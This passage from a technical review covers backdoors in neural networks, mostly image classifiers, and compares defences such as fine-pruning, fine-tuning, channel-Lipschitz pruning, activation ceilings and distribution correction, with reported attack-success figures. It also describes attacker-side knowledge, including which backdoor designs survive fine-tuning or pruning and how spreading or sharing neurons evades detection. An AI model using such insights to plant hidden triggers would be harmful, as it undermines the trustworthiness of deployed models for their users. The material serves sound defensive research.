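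This suggests a combined defence, which Liu and colleagues call fine-pruning. Pruning removes a dormant backdoor, and fine-tuning then works on whatever the backdoor shares with the normal task. They measured attack success after each defence:

| Network | Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Dormant | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Shared | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
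| Speech | Dormant | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Shared | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Road signs | Dormant | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Road signs | Shared | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, though it did less well against some newer attacks in later comparisons.

The road-sign results fit the argument about fine-tuning well. By Liu and colleagues' definition of success, after fine-tuning, the network with the dormant backdoor still classified only about 7% of triggered signs correctly, while the network with the shared backdoor classified about 51% correctly.

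The other two networks don't support the claim that fine-tuning can't reach dormant neurons. On faces, fine-tuning removed both backdoors completely. The dormant neurons may have fired on a few clean faces, or fine-tuning may have changed earlier layers so that the sunglasses no longer activated them. On speech, the shared backdoor survived fine-tuning better than the dormant one, with attack success of 52.0% against 43.5%. Liu and colleagues write that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should choose the dormant backdoor, but in their payoff table for speech the shared one works better for the attacker. The defender's score, clean accuracy minus attack success, is 0.468 against the shared backdoor and 0.555 against the dormant one. The results have no error bars, so the gap on speech could be noise, but even then only one of the three networks would support the claim.

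### Does clean training reach the backdoor?

Later researchers have looked at gradients, which determine how much each weight changes in training. If dormancy protects a backdoor, gradients on clean data should be close to zero in the backdoor neurons and larger elsewhere. *BAN* (2024), which proposes another defence, repeats the explanation that clean fine-tuning fails because it doesn't activate the backdoor.

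Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They fine-tuned an image classifier with a Blend backdoor for 100 passes through 5% of the clean training data, and attack success fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. They then ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by trigger-activated change. Gradients were tiny throughout the layer, with no clear difference between the neurons most and least affected by the trigger. They attribute this to the network already fitting the clean data, which leaves fine-tuning almost nothing to correct. In the formula above, ∂L/∂a is near zero even when the neuron is active.

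*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) similarly reports that fine-tuned weights tended to stay near their starting point, in a region where the backdoor kept working, even when fine-tuning used all the accessible clean samples. Moving the weights further away helped to remove the backdoor.

In speech recognition, the gradients were the opposite of what the dormancy argument implies. In *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025) removed neurons one at a time and measured the change in loss on clean and triggered recordings. They called a neuron "hybrid" if removing it increased both losses, which is close to a causal definition of a shared neuron. On most clean inputs, hybrid and backdoor neurons had larger gradients than neurons that served only the normal task. Yet ordinary fine-tuning left attack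 success between 72% and 100% in the three attacks they tested it on. Adding a penalty on large gradients reduced success to between 0.2% and 16%, and the network they examined afterwards had fewer hybrid and backdoor neurons.

Fine-tuning can directly change a neuron only if that neuron is active on clean data, but this activity doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will remove the neuron's response to the trigger. Fine-tuning lowers the error on clean inputs, and a shared neuron can keep responding to the trigger without adding to that error.

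### Overlap that protects a backdoor

Some later results suggest that overlap makes a backdoor harder to fine-tune away. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, varied the share of poisoned training pictures. Fine-tuning generally removed the backdoor when that share was 10% or more and failed when it was lower. Across four attacks that poisoned 1% or 0.5% of the pictures, fine-tuning lowered the average attack success rate only from 89.9% to 74.4%.

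Min and colleagues blame entangled features. They drew two-dimensional maps of the activations just before the final classifier. With 10% poisoning, triggered pictures formed their own cluster, but with 1% poisoning they mixed with clean pictures of the target class. To test the idea, Min and colleagues replaced the final classifier with random weights, froze it and retrained the layers below on clean data, which forced the features to move. Average attack success dropped to 15.1%, and clean accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

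This is good evidence that moving the features helps, but weaker evidence that overlap was the obstacle. Changing the amount of poisoning affects other things besides overlap, and a map of whole activation patterns doesn't identify individual shared neurons. Fine-tuning results also vary a lot between laboratories. Min and colleagues report that fine-tuning was effective against Blend at 10% poisoning, while Zhu and colleagues were left with 82.2% for the same attack, dataset and poisoning rate. The networks differed slightly, and each group chose its own fine-tuning settings, which may matter as much as how the network stores the backdoor.

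A backdoor that overlaps with the normal task can still be removed. Min and colleagues' final method also pushes the classifier's weights away from their original values. It cut the success rate from 83.0% to 1.4% for an attack designed to blur the separation between clean and triggered features.

*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) reports a related pattern in image networks that a user later fine-tunes for a new task. Backdoors tended to survive clean fine-tuning better in poisoned networks that had learned the normal task better, with a correlation of 0.54. The paper interprets this as evidence that joint learning puts the backdoor in the same feature space as the normal task. That would explain the result, but the correlation uses clean accuracy rather than a measurement of overlap, and clean accuracy accounts for less than a third of the variation in backdoor survival.

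The rest of Jia and colleagues' work on watermarks comes closest to a second forced-sharing experiment. In a small digit classifier, an ordinary watermark activated fewer neurons than normal digits did, and different ones. Jia and colleagues then trained networks to represent watermarked and normal inputs similarly, and pruned copies of these networks. Pruning enough to bring the watermark's success below 20% lowered accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, much as in Liu and colleagues' study. Fine-pruning left the watermark's success at around 20% even after removing half the neurons. However, the watermarked model had labeled the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning could have restored the watermark in the copy.

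In another test, which avoids this problem, they fine-tuned a copied network for German road signs on a different road-sign dataset. Tuning only the last layers left the watermark unaffected. Tuning every layer weakened it at higher learning rates, but the network lost its earlier learning before it lost the watermark. This counts against the idea that clean data easily erases a shared backdoor, although the test doesn't show whether an ordinary watermark would have done any worse.

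*On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares watermarks trained with and without a method that ties the watermark to the model's normal function and spreads it across neurons. With 80% pruning, the watermark worked more than 90% of the time with the method and less than 20% of the time without it. The method also made the watermark more resistant to fine-tuning. Because the method changes both how much the watermark overlaps with normal work and how widely it is spread, either change could be responsible.

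### Sharing that nobody forced

Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that someone who controls training can force a backdoor and a normal task onto the same neurons in fairly small convolutional networks. It can't show that ordinary poisoning does this, and the ordinary backdoors in the same study had dormant neurons. All three networks used ReLU activations and none was a transformer. Liu and colleagues caution that their defence may not work on other architectures.

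Some neurons come to serve both the trigger and the normal task even when the attack doesn't force them to. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) backdoored ResNet18 image classifiers with six standard attacks, then removed single filters, each of which corresponds to one channel and so one neuron. Removing some of these neurons raised the loss on both clean and triggered pictures. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) also found such neurons in a ResNet18 and noted that they make it harder to decide what to prune.

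These tests are causal, unlike the early comparisons of average activations. But the threshold for overlap is low. Any increase above zero puts a neuron in the overlapping region, even if it matters a great deal to the trigger and hardly at all to clean pictures. Li and colleagues also assume that a hybrid filter contains separate weights for the two tasks. If so, a defender could in principle remove the backdoor's weights and keep the rest of the neuron, but Li and colleagues don't test this directly.

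In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) studied larger models, based on CLIP, which links pictures with text. They found that the weight changes that encode a backdoor are largely separate from those for normal tasks. When they knew the attack, they could erase the backdoor almost completely and keep 96% of clean accuracy on average. But a neuron has many weights, and two tasks can change them in independent directions, so the backdoor and the normal tasks could still share neurons.

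*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined a more extreme case by searching models that nobody had poisoned for patterns that act like triggers, which it calls natural backdoors. Fine-pruning, limited to a 2% loss of accuracy, had no effect on one class of these patterns and only slightly weakened another. This is unsurprising, according to the paper, because such defences aim to remove abnormal behaviour added by an attacker while preserving normal functions. If a pattern works entirely through features the model learned for its normal task, there is no added behaviour for these defences to remove.

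## Measurements of how concentrated backdoors are and how well pruning removes them

Unless an attacker forces a backdoor to share neurons with normal work, it usually depends on a few neurons that respond to the trigger much more strongly than the rest. The broadest evidence comes from Xu and Koffas, who tested 12 published attacks and 17 defences, mainly on ResNet18 classifiers trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Four of the defences prune neurons and five fine-tune the network. The others try to detect backdoored models, triggered inputs or poisoned training data.

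Some of the 12 attacks are already designed for stealth. WaNet warps each picture too slightly for a person to notice, and Adap-Blend is designed to make triggered pictures produce activations like those of clean ones. Xu and Koffas found that such backdoors mostly don't look normal when neurons are examined individually.

### Measuring a neuron's response to the trigger

Their measure is the trigger-activated change (TAC), which Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced. For neuron k,

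TAC_k = average over clean pictures x of ‖a_k(x) − a_k(x with trigger)‖

In an image network, a_k(x) is a map with one activation for each position in the picture. The double bars give the size of the difference between the two maps, which is never negative. If a trigger raises a neuron by 4 on half the pictures and lowers it by 4 on the other half, the signed average given earlier is 0, but this measure is 4. It is also high for a neuron that the trigger switches off.

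Like the signed average, it requires running each picture again with the trigger added, so only someone who knows the trigger can compute it.

Xu and Koffas plotted TAC for 512 neurons in each network. The values were much higher in backdoored networks than in clean ones, and a few neurons stood out, even for attacks with invisible triggers. They then tried different thresholds, each time removing every neuron whose TAC was above the threshold. For all ten attacks they tested this way, removing neurons above some threshold eliminated the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high.

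This is good evidence that the classifiers didn't need the neurons these backdoors depended on most. It doesn't show that those neurons were inactive on clean pictures, since other neurons may have done the same normal work.

### Choosing neurons without the trigger

Since real defenders can't compute TAC, each pruning method has to use some other sign of a backdoor neuron. Xu and Koffas tested four:

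- **Fine-Pruning** removes neurons with low average activity on clean data, then fine-tunes the network.
- **Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP)** adds small amounts of noise to neurons' weights, choosing the noise that most increases errors on clean data. It then removes the neurons that are most sensitive to this noise. The idea is that the noise can activate a backdoor even without the trigger.
- **Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning (CLP)** removes neurons that could respond unusually sharply to a small change in the input.
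- **Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP)** makes the network unlearn the clean task, then learns which neurons to keep in order to recover it. It removes neurons that the recovery doesn't need.

CLP is the only one of the four that needs no data, since it estimates the sharpness of a neuron's response from the weights. A neuron's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in the input that caused it. Zheng and colleagues use an upper bound on this ratio. For neuron k in layer l,

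Lipschitz constant of neuron k ≤ ‖w_k‖ × σ(W_1) × σ(W_2) × … × σ(W_{l−1})

Here w_k is the neuron's incoming weights, and σ(W_i) is the largest factor by which the weights of layer i can amplify a change in the layer's input. All neurons in a layer share the same σ terms, so comparing the neurons only requires comparing the size of their incoming weights. CLP removes a neuron if this size exceeds the layer's average by more than u standard deviations, with u usually set to 3 for CIFAR10.

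The reasoning is that a small trigger has to cause a large change somewhere. In a network with a BadNets backdoor, Zheng and colleagues found that most neurons with extremely high TAC also had an unusually high bound. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that among neurons that mattered equally to the clean task, most of those that contributed to the backdoor had larger weights.

Fine-Pruning would tend to keep a neuron that serves both the backdoor and the clean task, because the neuron is active on clean data. RNP would keep it if the clean task needed it. In either case, the backdoor might survive. CLP ignores what a neuron does on clean data, so it would remove a shared neuron that had large weights, and clean accuracy would drop.

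### What pruning removed

The table gives three contrasting results from Xu and Koffas. Each cell shows the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, both in percent. FT-SAM is a fine-tuning method.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 / 93.1 | 71.7 / 92.4 | 1.1 / 91.6 | 49.0 / 89.0 | 13.8 / 84.0 | 2.8 / 92.0 |
| WaNet | 99.4 / 93.6 | 4.6 / 93.0 | 0.5 / 91.1 | 2.1 / 91.5 | 3.2 / 92.9 | 1.0 / 90.9 |
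| Adap-Blend | 99.7 / 92.7 | 95.5 / 92.1 | 67.7 / 86.5 | 99.6 / 92.5 | 1.6 / 78.6 | 22.4 / 91.2 |

WaNet's trigger is much harder to see than the BadNets patch, yet every pruning method nearly eliminated the WaNet backdoor. Xu and Koffas suggest that an attack that barely changes the image needs stronger features inside the network to succeed. Making the trigger harder for people to see may therefore make the backdoor easier to find in the neurons.

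Adap-Blend looks more like a shared backdoor. Fine-Pruning and CLP left it almost untouched, and RNP removed it but lowered clean accuracy by 14 percentage points. But RNP also lowered clean accuracy by nine points on BadNets, which Zheng and colleagues removed from a ResNet18 with a loss of only 0.4 points, so a large loss of accuracy can simply mean that a method removed the wrong neurons.

The results also depend on the network and the task. Xu and Koffas repeated eight of the attacks on a different network, InceptionNeXt, trained to sort larger photographs into 200 classes. CLP left six of them with a success rate above 60%, compared with only one of the same eight on CIFAR10. So the evidence that backdoors concentrate in a few easily removed neurons is strongest for small classifiers.

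### Why fine-tuning did better

Xu and Koffas conclude that fine-tuning generally works better than pruning. Their CIFAR10 results support this for one method, FT-SAM, but not for fine-tuning as a whole. Across the 12 attacks, the average attack success rate was 29.4% after pruning (four methods) and 29.0% after fine-tuning (five methods). FT-SAM reduced it to 5.4%, while the other four fine-tuning methods averaged 35%. The best pruning method, ANP, reduced it to 16%.

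Zhu and colleagues proposed FT-SAM after finding that ordinary fine-tuning gave backdoor neurons almost no gradient. At each step, FT-SAM shifts the weights slightly in a direction that increases the error on clean data, computes the correction at that point, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights that keep working when they change a little, and it reduces unusually large weights. Since many backdoors depend on neurons with large weights, FT-SAM can weaken the backdoors without first identifying those neurons.

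Xu and Koffas conjecture a more general explanation, which is that pruning changes only a few neurons, whereas fine-tuning can adjust all of them. When they compared weights before and after each defence, they found that CLP had altered a few neurons in the BadNets network. FT-SAM had also changed a few neurons much more than the rest, but it could adjust the others too.

Iwahana and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They argue that pruning methods often fail because their choice of neurons agrees poorly with TAC, so they estimated TAC in the network's last hidden layer from clean pictures alone. For each class, they looked for the smallest vector s that would push every clean picture into that class when added to its activations:

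minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j) · (x_i + s) ≥ 0 for every picture i and every other class j

Here x_i is a picture's activations in that layer, and w_k and w_j are the weights that produce the scores for classes k and j. The condition requires class k to score at least as high as every other class. A backdoor creates a shortcut to its target class, so the vector for that class should be unusually short. That vector was the shortest in all 18 combinations of six attacks and three datasets, and it closely matched the true TAC.

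Iwahana and colleagues then used this vector in two defences. Fine-tuning the network to give the right answer even with s added worked better than pruning neurons based on s. Both defences used the same estimate, so a better choice of neurons can't explain the difference. Fine-tuning can reduce a neuron's response to the trigger while keeping its normal function, which would be especially useful if the backdoor shares neurons with normal work. It can also adjust many neurons slightly, which would help even if none were shared.

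Networks fine-tuned with the new method had an average attack success rate of 2.4% on CIFAR10, about the same as the 2.0% with FT-SAM. On a set of German road signs, the rate was 2.4% with the new method and 34% with FT-SAM.

Pruning may still be the better choice when clean data is scarce. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning defences lose more of their effectiveness when data is limited. It also points out that a defence can stop an attack without restoring the right answer. A repaired sign classifier might stop classifying a stickered stop sign as "speed limit" and classify it as "yield" instead.

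### The same attack in four studies

Results for a single attack vary so much that one failed defence is weak evidence of where a backdoor sits. Four groups tested BadNets on CIFAR10 with ResNet18 or a close variant. *CL-Guard*, by Xiao, Huang and colleagues, reports one of these tests, which was run to compare existing defences with their own. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence, in percent.

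| Study | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 3.0 | 5.4 | 1.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Xu and Koffas | 71.7 | 1.1 | 49.0 | 13.8 | 2.8 |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 100 | 2.7 | 33.1 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 1.0 | 86.2 | not tested | not tested | 1.7 |

After Fine-Pruning, the attack success rate ranged from 1% to 100% across studies. ANP succeeded in three studies, but in a fourth it left most of the backdoor in place and reduced clean accuracy from 91.7% to 58.4%.

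The groups gave the defences different amounts of clean data, from 1% to 10% of the training set, and poisoned different shares of the training pictures. Zheng and colleagues tuned each competing defence for its best performance, while Xiao and colleagues used default settings. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, so can't tune a defence to reduce it.

The threshold matters for CLP too. Zheng and colleagues found that a threshold of u = 9 was about right for the VGG-16 network but didn't work for the other networks they tried. When Iwahana and colleagues applied CLP to a WaNet backdoor, clean accuracy fell to 10% and attack success was 100%. A network with ten classes would get these results if it gave the attacker's chosen answer to every picture. Xu and Koffas also used CLP against WaNet, but got clean accuracy of 91.5% and attack success of 2.1%.

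### Spread out is not the same as shared

In the study by Xu and Koffas, one backdoor that was spread across many neurons kept a success rate between 85% and nearly 100% under the four pruning defences. This does not show that the backdoor hides in neurons that do normal work, because a backdoor can be spread across many neurons without sharing them with normal tasks.

Suppose a unit in the next layer adds up the activations of 512 neurons, and the trigger has to raise this sum by 50. It could raise ten neurons by 5 each, or 250 neurons by 0.2 each. Only the ten neurons would stand out in a plot of TAC. In both cases, the neurons could be silent on clean pictures, or they could also detect octagons and numerals. TAC doesn't show which, because it measures only how much the trigger changes a neuron's activation.

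A backdoor can also share neurons with the clean task while using only a small part of a layer. In the networks that Liu and colleagues trained to share neurons, clean and triggered inputs together activated at most about a sixth of the layer. Pruning failed because the clean task depended on those few neurons.

When Xu and Koffas removed the neurons with the highest TAC from the network with the spread-out backdoor, clean accuracy fell, as it would if the backdoor shared neurons with normal work. They infer that this network's backdoor neurons are hard to separate from normal ones without harming normal performance.

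Pruning might also reduce accuracy when a backdoor is spread across many dedicated neurons. If no neuron has a much higher TAC than the others, a threshold low enough to remove most of the backdoor will also remove many normal neurons that react slightly to the trigger. Accuracy would then fall even if no neuron did important work for both tasks.

Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would help to separate the two explanations. If accuracy fell just as much, the loss would be weak evidence that the backdoor and the normal task share neurons. A better test, which Li and colleagues used on ordinary backdoors, is to remove one neuron at a time and check whether both tasks suffer. Even this test can miss neurons in a widely spread backdoor, since removing any one of them may change very little. Researchers would then have to remove or patch groups of neurons.

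A pruning defence can also succeed in a network where most neurons are shared, so its success doesn't show that the backdoor uses mostly separate neurons. Dunnett and colleagues designed their defence for such networks. It learns one mask meant to remove the backdoor and an inverse mask meant to keep the backdoor and break the clean task. Both masks keep most neurons as a shared backbone, and the defence sorts only a small selected group into "clean" and "backdoor".

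Dunnett and colleagues report that this works better than earlier pruning methods. But the shared backbone is partly a practical choice, because without it the two masks would have to divide the whole network into two separate working networks. The method's success therefore shows that removing a backdoor doesn't require completely separating the neurons, but it doesn't measure how many neurons are important for both tasks.

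### When the trigger's effect depends on the true class

Some backdoors have to use the network's normal recognition of the input. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger changes each class to the next one on a list, so "stop" might become "yield" and "yield" might become "speed limit". The network has to recognise the sign to produce the wrong label the attacker wants. The road-sign attack in *Fine-Pruning* didn't require this because it didn't target a particular wrong label.

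*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) argues that All-to-X attacks undermine Fine-Pruning's assumption that backdoors use separate neurons, because the network recognizes triggered and clean pictures in a very similar way. Some of Zheng and colleagues' results with an all-to-all version of BadNets fit this argument. The attack still succeeded 66.8% of the time after Fine-Pruning and 86.2% of the time after ANP.

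But CLP reduced the success rate from 93.9% to 1.1%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The backdoor and the normal task probably shared the neurons that recognised the object, while other, expendable neurons registered the trigger, much like the reader unit in the earlier worked example. Removing those expendable neurons would stop the attack and leave the shared ones intact. Pruning can therefore remove even a backdoor that depends heavily on normal features.

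### An intrusion detector in which pruning failed

*Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bachl, Hartl et al., 2019) makes the clearest claim that an ordinary backdoor shares most of its neurons with normal work. It tested a different kind of neural network, trained to distinguish attacks on a computer network from normal traffic. Each neural network had five layers of 512 neurons. The trigger was a small variation in a packet setting that normally stays constant throughout a connection, and it made the detector classify an attack as harmless. The backdoor worked on at least 99.8% of triggered connections, and accuracy on ordinary traffic was about 99%.

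Bachl and colleagues pruned the least active neurons from all layers, from only the first layer, and from only the last. None of these methods removed the backdoor, and removing too many neurons reduced normal accuracy. The backdoor also survived when they ranked neurons by how often they fired instead of how strongly, and when they reversed it so that it made harmless traffic look like an attack. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor so slowly that training a new model took less computation.

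To find out why, they calculated the correlation between each neuron's activation and the presence of the trigger. They expected a correlation of 1 for a dedicated backdoor neuron and 0 for a normal neuron. Most values lay in between, so they concluded that most neurons were responsible for both the backdoor and regular traffic.

The correlations are weaker evidence than this suggests, because intermediate values can occur without any neuron being shared. In an invented dataset, half the connections are harmless, a quarter are attacks without the trigger and a quarter are attacks with it. A dedicated backdoor neuron that fires for 40% of the triggered attacks and for nothing else has a correlation of 0.58 with the trigger. So does a neuron that fires for every attack and doesn't respond to the trigger at all.

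The pruning results are more informative, because they show that removing rarely used neurons wasn't enough to stop the attack. Three things could explain this: neurons shared between the backdoor and normal classification, a trigger that works by turning down normally active neurons, or several dedicated neurons that can replace one another. Bachl and colleagues didn't test how each neuron affects both normal classification and the backdoor.

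Their experiments with random forests show more clearly one way that sharing can arise. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts an input through yes-or-no questions until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf. Bachl and colleagues removed the leaves that clean traffic rarely or never reached. On one dataset, this reduced the backdoor's success rate to close to zero and kept normal accuracy above 99%. On the other, the backdoor still worked about 30% of the time.

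They attribute the difference to the clean data. In the first dataset, only seven connections out of more than two million naturally showed the kind of variation that served as the trigger, so almost no clean traffic reached the backdoor's leaves. The second had 965 such connections, and some of the leaves that handled the trigger also handled normal traffic.

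## Detection from the range of values a neuron takes

A pruning defence either keeps a neuron or removes it, and neither choice is good if the red-octagon neuron also responds to the sticker. But the neuron's responses to the octagon and the sticker may differ in size. A defender who looks at the full range of its values might be able to identify those caused by the trigger and suppress only those.

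### Two populations in one neuron

The researchers who developed CLP also studied how each neuron's values are distributed. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, recorded pre-activations, a neuron's values before the ReLU. For each picture, they took the highest value in the neuron's channel. Most neurons' values roughly followed a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. In backdoored networks, some neurons had two bell curves, one for clean pictures and one for triggered pictures. They model a neuron as

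pre-activation ~ (1 − ρ) N(μ, σ²) + ρ N(μ̂, σ̂²)

Here ρ is the share of the data that is poisoned, and N(μ, σ²) is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². Symbols with hats describe triggered pictures.

The method defines a backdoor neuron as one whose removal weakens the backdoor by more than a set amount. It assumes that the network has at least one such neuron, and that the curves μ and μ̂ are far apart in backdoor neurons and nearly coincide in all others. The definition does not depend on what the neuron does on clean pictures, so a shared neuron qualifies if the trigger moves its values far enough.

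Zheng and colleagues propose two indices for finding these neurons. To compute the entropy index, the defender needs the poisoned training set but doesn't have to know which pictures are poisoned. Differential entropy, h = −∫ p(z) ln p(z) dz, measures how unpredictable a value is. For a given variance, the Gaussian distribution has the highest entropy, so the defender rescales every neuron's values to a variance of 1 and looks for neurons with unusually low entropy.

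The divergence index needs only the model and some clean pictures. It uses batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each neuron's values with a mean and variance recorded during training. If the training set contained triggered pictures, the recorded numbers describe both populations, while the defender's clean pictures show only one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the mismatch:

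D = ln(σ_BN / σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ_BN)²) / (2σ_BN²) − ½

Here μ and σ come from the clean pictures, and μ_BN and σ_BN from the stored record. D is zero when they agree.

### A worked example

Suppose a neuron's values on clean pictures have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and the sticker moves the mean to 8 without changing the variance. If 10% of the training pictures are poisoned, the mixture has a mean of 2.6 and a variance of 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 6² = 4.24. Its entropy after rescaling is about 1.02, compared with 1.42 for a Gaussian. The divergence is ln(2.06) + 1.36/8.48 − 0.5, or about 0.38. This neuron would stand out on both indices in a layer of ordinary ones.

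Now suppose nobody has poisoned the network, but 10% of its pictures contain red octagons, which affect the neuron exactly as the sticker did. The entropy is again 1.02, so the first index flags a normal neuron. The divergence is zero because octagons are equally common in the training set and in the defender's clean pictures. The divergence index is therefore better suited to polysemantic neurons, which may have several populations without any trigger. However, it depends on the amount of poisoning, and in the first example the divergence drops from 0.38 to 0.02 if 1% of pictures are poisoned instead of 10%.

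### What the indices found

Zheng and colleagues pruned every neuron whose index differed from its layer's average by more than three standard deviations in the suspicious direction. They tested seven attacks on ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR10, with 10% of the data poisoned. Attack success fell from at least 93.9% to between 0.6% and 8.9%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, pruning with either index reduced the success rates of six of the seven attacks to below 2%. The seventh attack, which blends a reflection into the picture, still succeeded 17% of the time with the entropy index and 24% with the divergence index. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this attack's two populations may lie closer together.

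The divergence index also reduced the success rate of the all-to-all version of BadNets from 93.9% to 0.7%. It needed only ten clean pictures against three of the attacks.

These methods still remove the whole neuron after flagging it. The small loss of accuracy shows that the classifiers could do without the flagged neurons, so these results don't show how well the indices would work on a neuron that both the backdoor and normal classification depend on.

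### Limiting a neuron's range

A defender can instead keep the neuron and cap its value. The earlier octagon neuron reaches 3 on clean pictures and 9 with the sticker, so a cap of 3 preserves its normal response and removes most of the trigger's effect. In the earlier example of coding by strength, where the feature gives 1 and the trigger gives 2, a cap of 1 would stop the reader unit from activating at all.

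*MM-BD* (2022) introduced a version of this defence that uses a few clean pictures to find the lowest workable ceiling for each neuron. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023) refined it, using one ceiling for each channel in convolutional layers. According to *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (2023), the defence might work because training can make the network respond so strongly to a trigger that the response overrides the features of the true class, and ceilings limit the strength of that response.

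Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UNIT*, designed their method partly for hybrid, or shared, neurons. UNIT replaces each activation a with min(a, c), where c is that neuron's ceiling. It chooses the ceilings in three steps:

1. Set each ceiling at the neuron's average on clean data plus four standard deviations.
2. Lower the ceilings gradually, by minimising the classification error on clean data plus a penalty on the sum of the ceilings.
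3. Check accuracy on separate clean pictures after each adjustment. If it has dropped by more than an allowed amount, normally 2%, halve the penalty. Otherwise, double it.

Setting every ceiling by the same rule works much less well than UNIT. Against DFST, an attack that gives pictures a sunny look, ceilings at 3.5 standard deviations above average left attack success at 20%. Ceilings at 1.5 standard deviations reduced it to 4%, but clean accuracy fell to 40%. UNIT also reduced attack success to 4% and kept clean accuracy at 91.6%.

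Cheng and colleagues tested 14 attacks on ResNet18 classifiers trained on CIFAR10, giving each defence 5% of the clean training data. The table shows averages for UNIT and three of the methods they compared it with.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 94.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 28.4% | 90.6% |
| Fine-Pruning | 20.2% | 89.7% |
| ANP | 27.3% | 91.0% |
| UNIT | 3.2% | 91.8% |

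UNIT's worst result was against Adap-Blend, which still had a 15% success rate. UNIT may be able to weaken attacks substantially with little loss of accuracy. In a test on one attack, the strictest accuracy limit lowered accuracy by 0.65 percentage points and reduced attack success from 100% to 4.0%. The usual limit lowered accuracy by 2.35 points and reduced attack success to 2.2%. UNIT also worked on a vision transformer with a BadNets backdoor, where attack success fell from 100% to 5.8% and accuracy fell by 3.2 points.

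### Why a ceiling suits shared neurons

UNIT's success doesn't show that these backdoors used shared neurons. A dedicated neuron does nothing useful on clean pictures, so UNIT can cap its output near zero, which has much the same effect as pruning it.

Cheng and colleagues also made a more informative comparison, between UNIT and a version that sets a value to zero when it exceeds the ceiling, instead of reducing it to the ceiling. Across six attacks, the zeroing version left an average attack success rate of 15.2%, compared with 5.6% for the normal version, and its clean accuracy was 0.8 points lower. They explain that setting a hybrid neuron to zero also discards its normal feature. The limit on lost accuracy may then force UNIT to choose higher ceilings, which let more of the backdoor through. This is only indirect evidence about pruning, because even the zeroing version doesn't change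 a neuron's value unless it exceeds the ceiling.

They also used RNP to prune a network with the reflection backdoor. Clean accuracy and attack success fell together as they removed more neurons, so they concluded that some neurons handled both tasks. But both could also fall together if RNP chose the wrong neurons. UNIT reduced this attack's success rate to 6.6% with a clean accuracy of 91.4%, so removing most of the backdoor didn't require losing much accuracy.

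A ceiling alone can't stop a trigger that works by lowering neurons' activations, as in the small watermarked network described earlier, so a defence against such triggers also needs a floor. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) uses both, and notes that a narrower range catches more of the backdoor but also alters more of the normal signal. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) applies a similar idea to SAE features in language models, fixing suspicious features at values taken from a reference model.

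### Moving the values back

A ceiling can also erase the information that a shared neuron carries. Suppose the octagon neuron gives 3 for a stop sign and 0 for a yield sign, and the sticker adds 6 to both. A ceiling of 3 reduces both the resulting values, 9 and 6, to 3, so the neuron no longer distinguishes the signs. Subtracting 6 would restore the original 3 and 0.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, use this kind of correction in a method called BNA. It first runs an existing detector that looks for a backdoor and estimates its trigger. It then adds the estimated trigger to clean pictures and adjusts each neuron so that its values match those on the same pictures without the trigger. The adjustment is

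h(z) = max(min((z − m)/s, upper limit), lower limit)

where m shifts the values, s rescales them and the limits cut off both tails. The network's trained weights stay the same. For a simplified network that separates two Gaussian classes, Li and colleagues prove that closing the gap between clean and triggered values steadily increases the share of triggered inputs that the network classifies correctly.

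The correction would distort clean pictures, so BNA uses it only when the original network classifies a picture as the suspected target class. If the corrected network gives a different class, BNA treats the picture as triggered and uses the new class. In the main CIFAR10 tests, this caught 92% to almost 100% of triggered pictures, but it also flagged 6% to 20% of clean pictures from the target classes.

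With 1,000 clean pictures, BNA reduced a BadNets backdoor's success from 95.7% to 1.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.3%. The network then classified 88.4% of triggered pictures correctly. BNA was less effective against Blend, where 12.8% of attacks still succeeded and the network classified only 62.5% of triggered pictures correctly. BNA can use more of a shared neuron's normal information than UNIT can, but it depends on a good estimate of the trigger.

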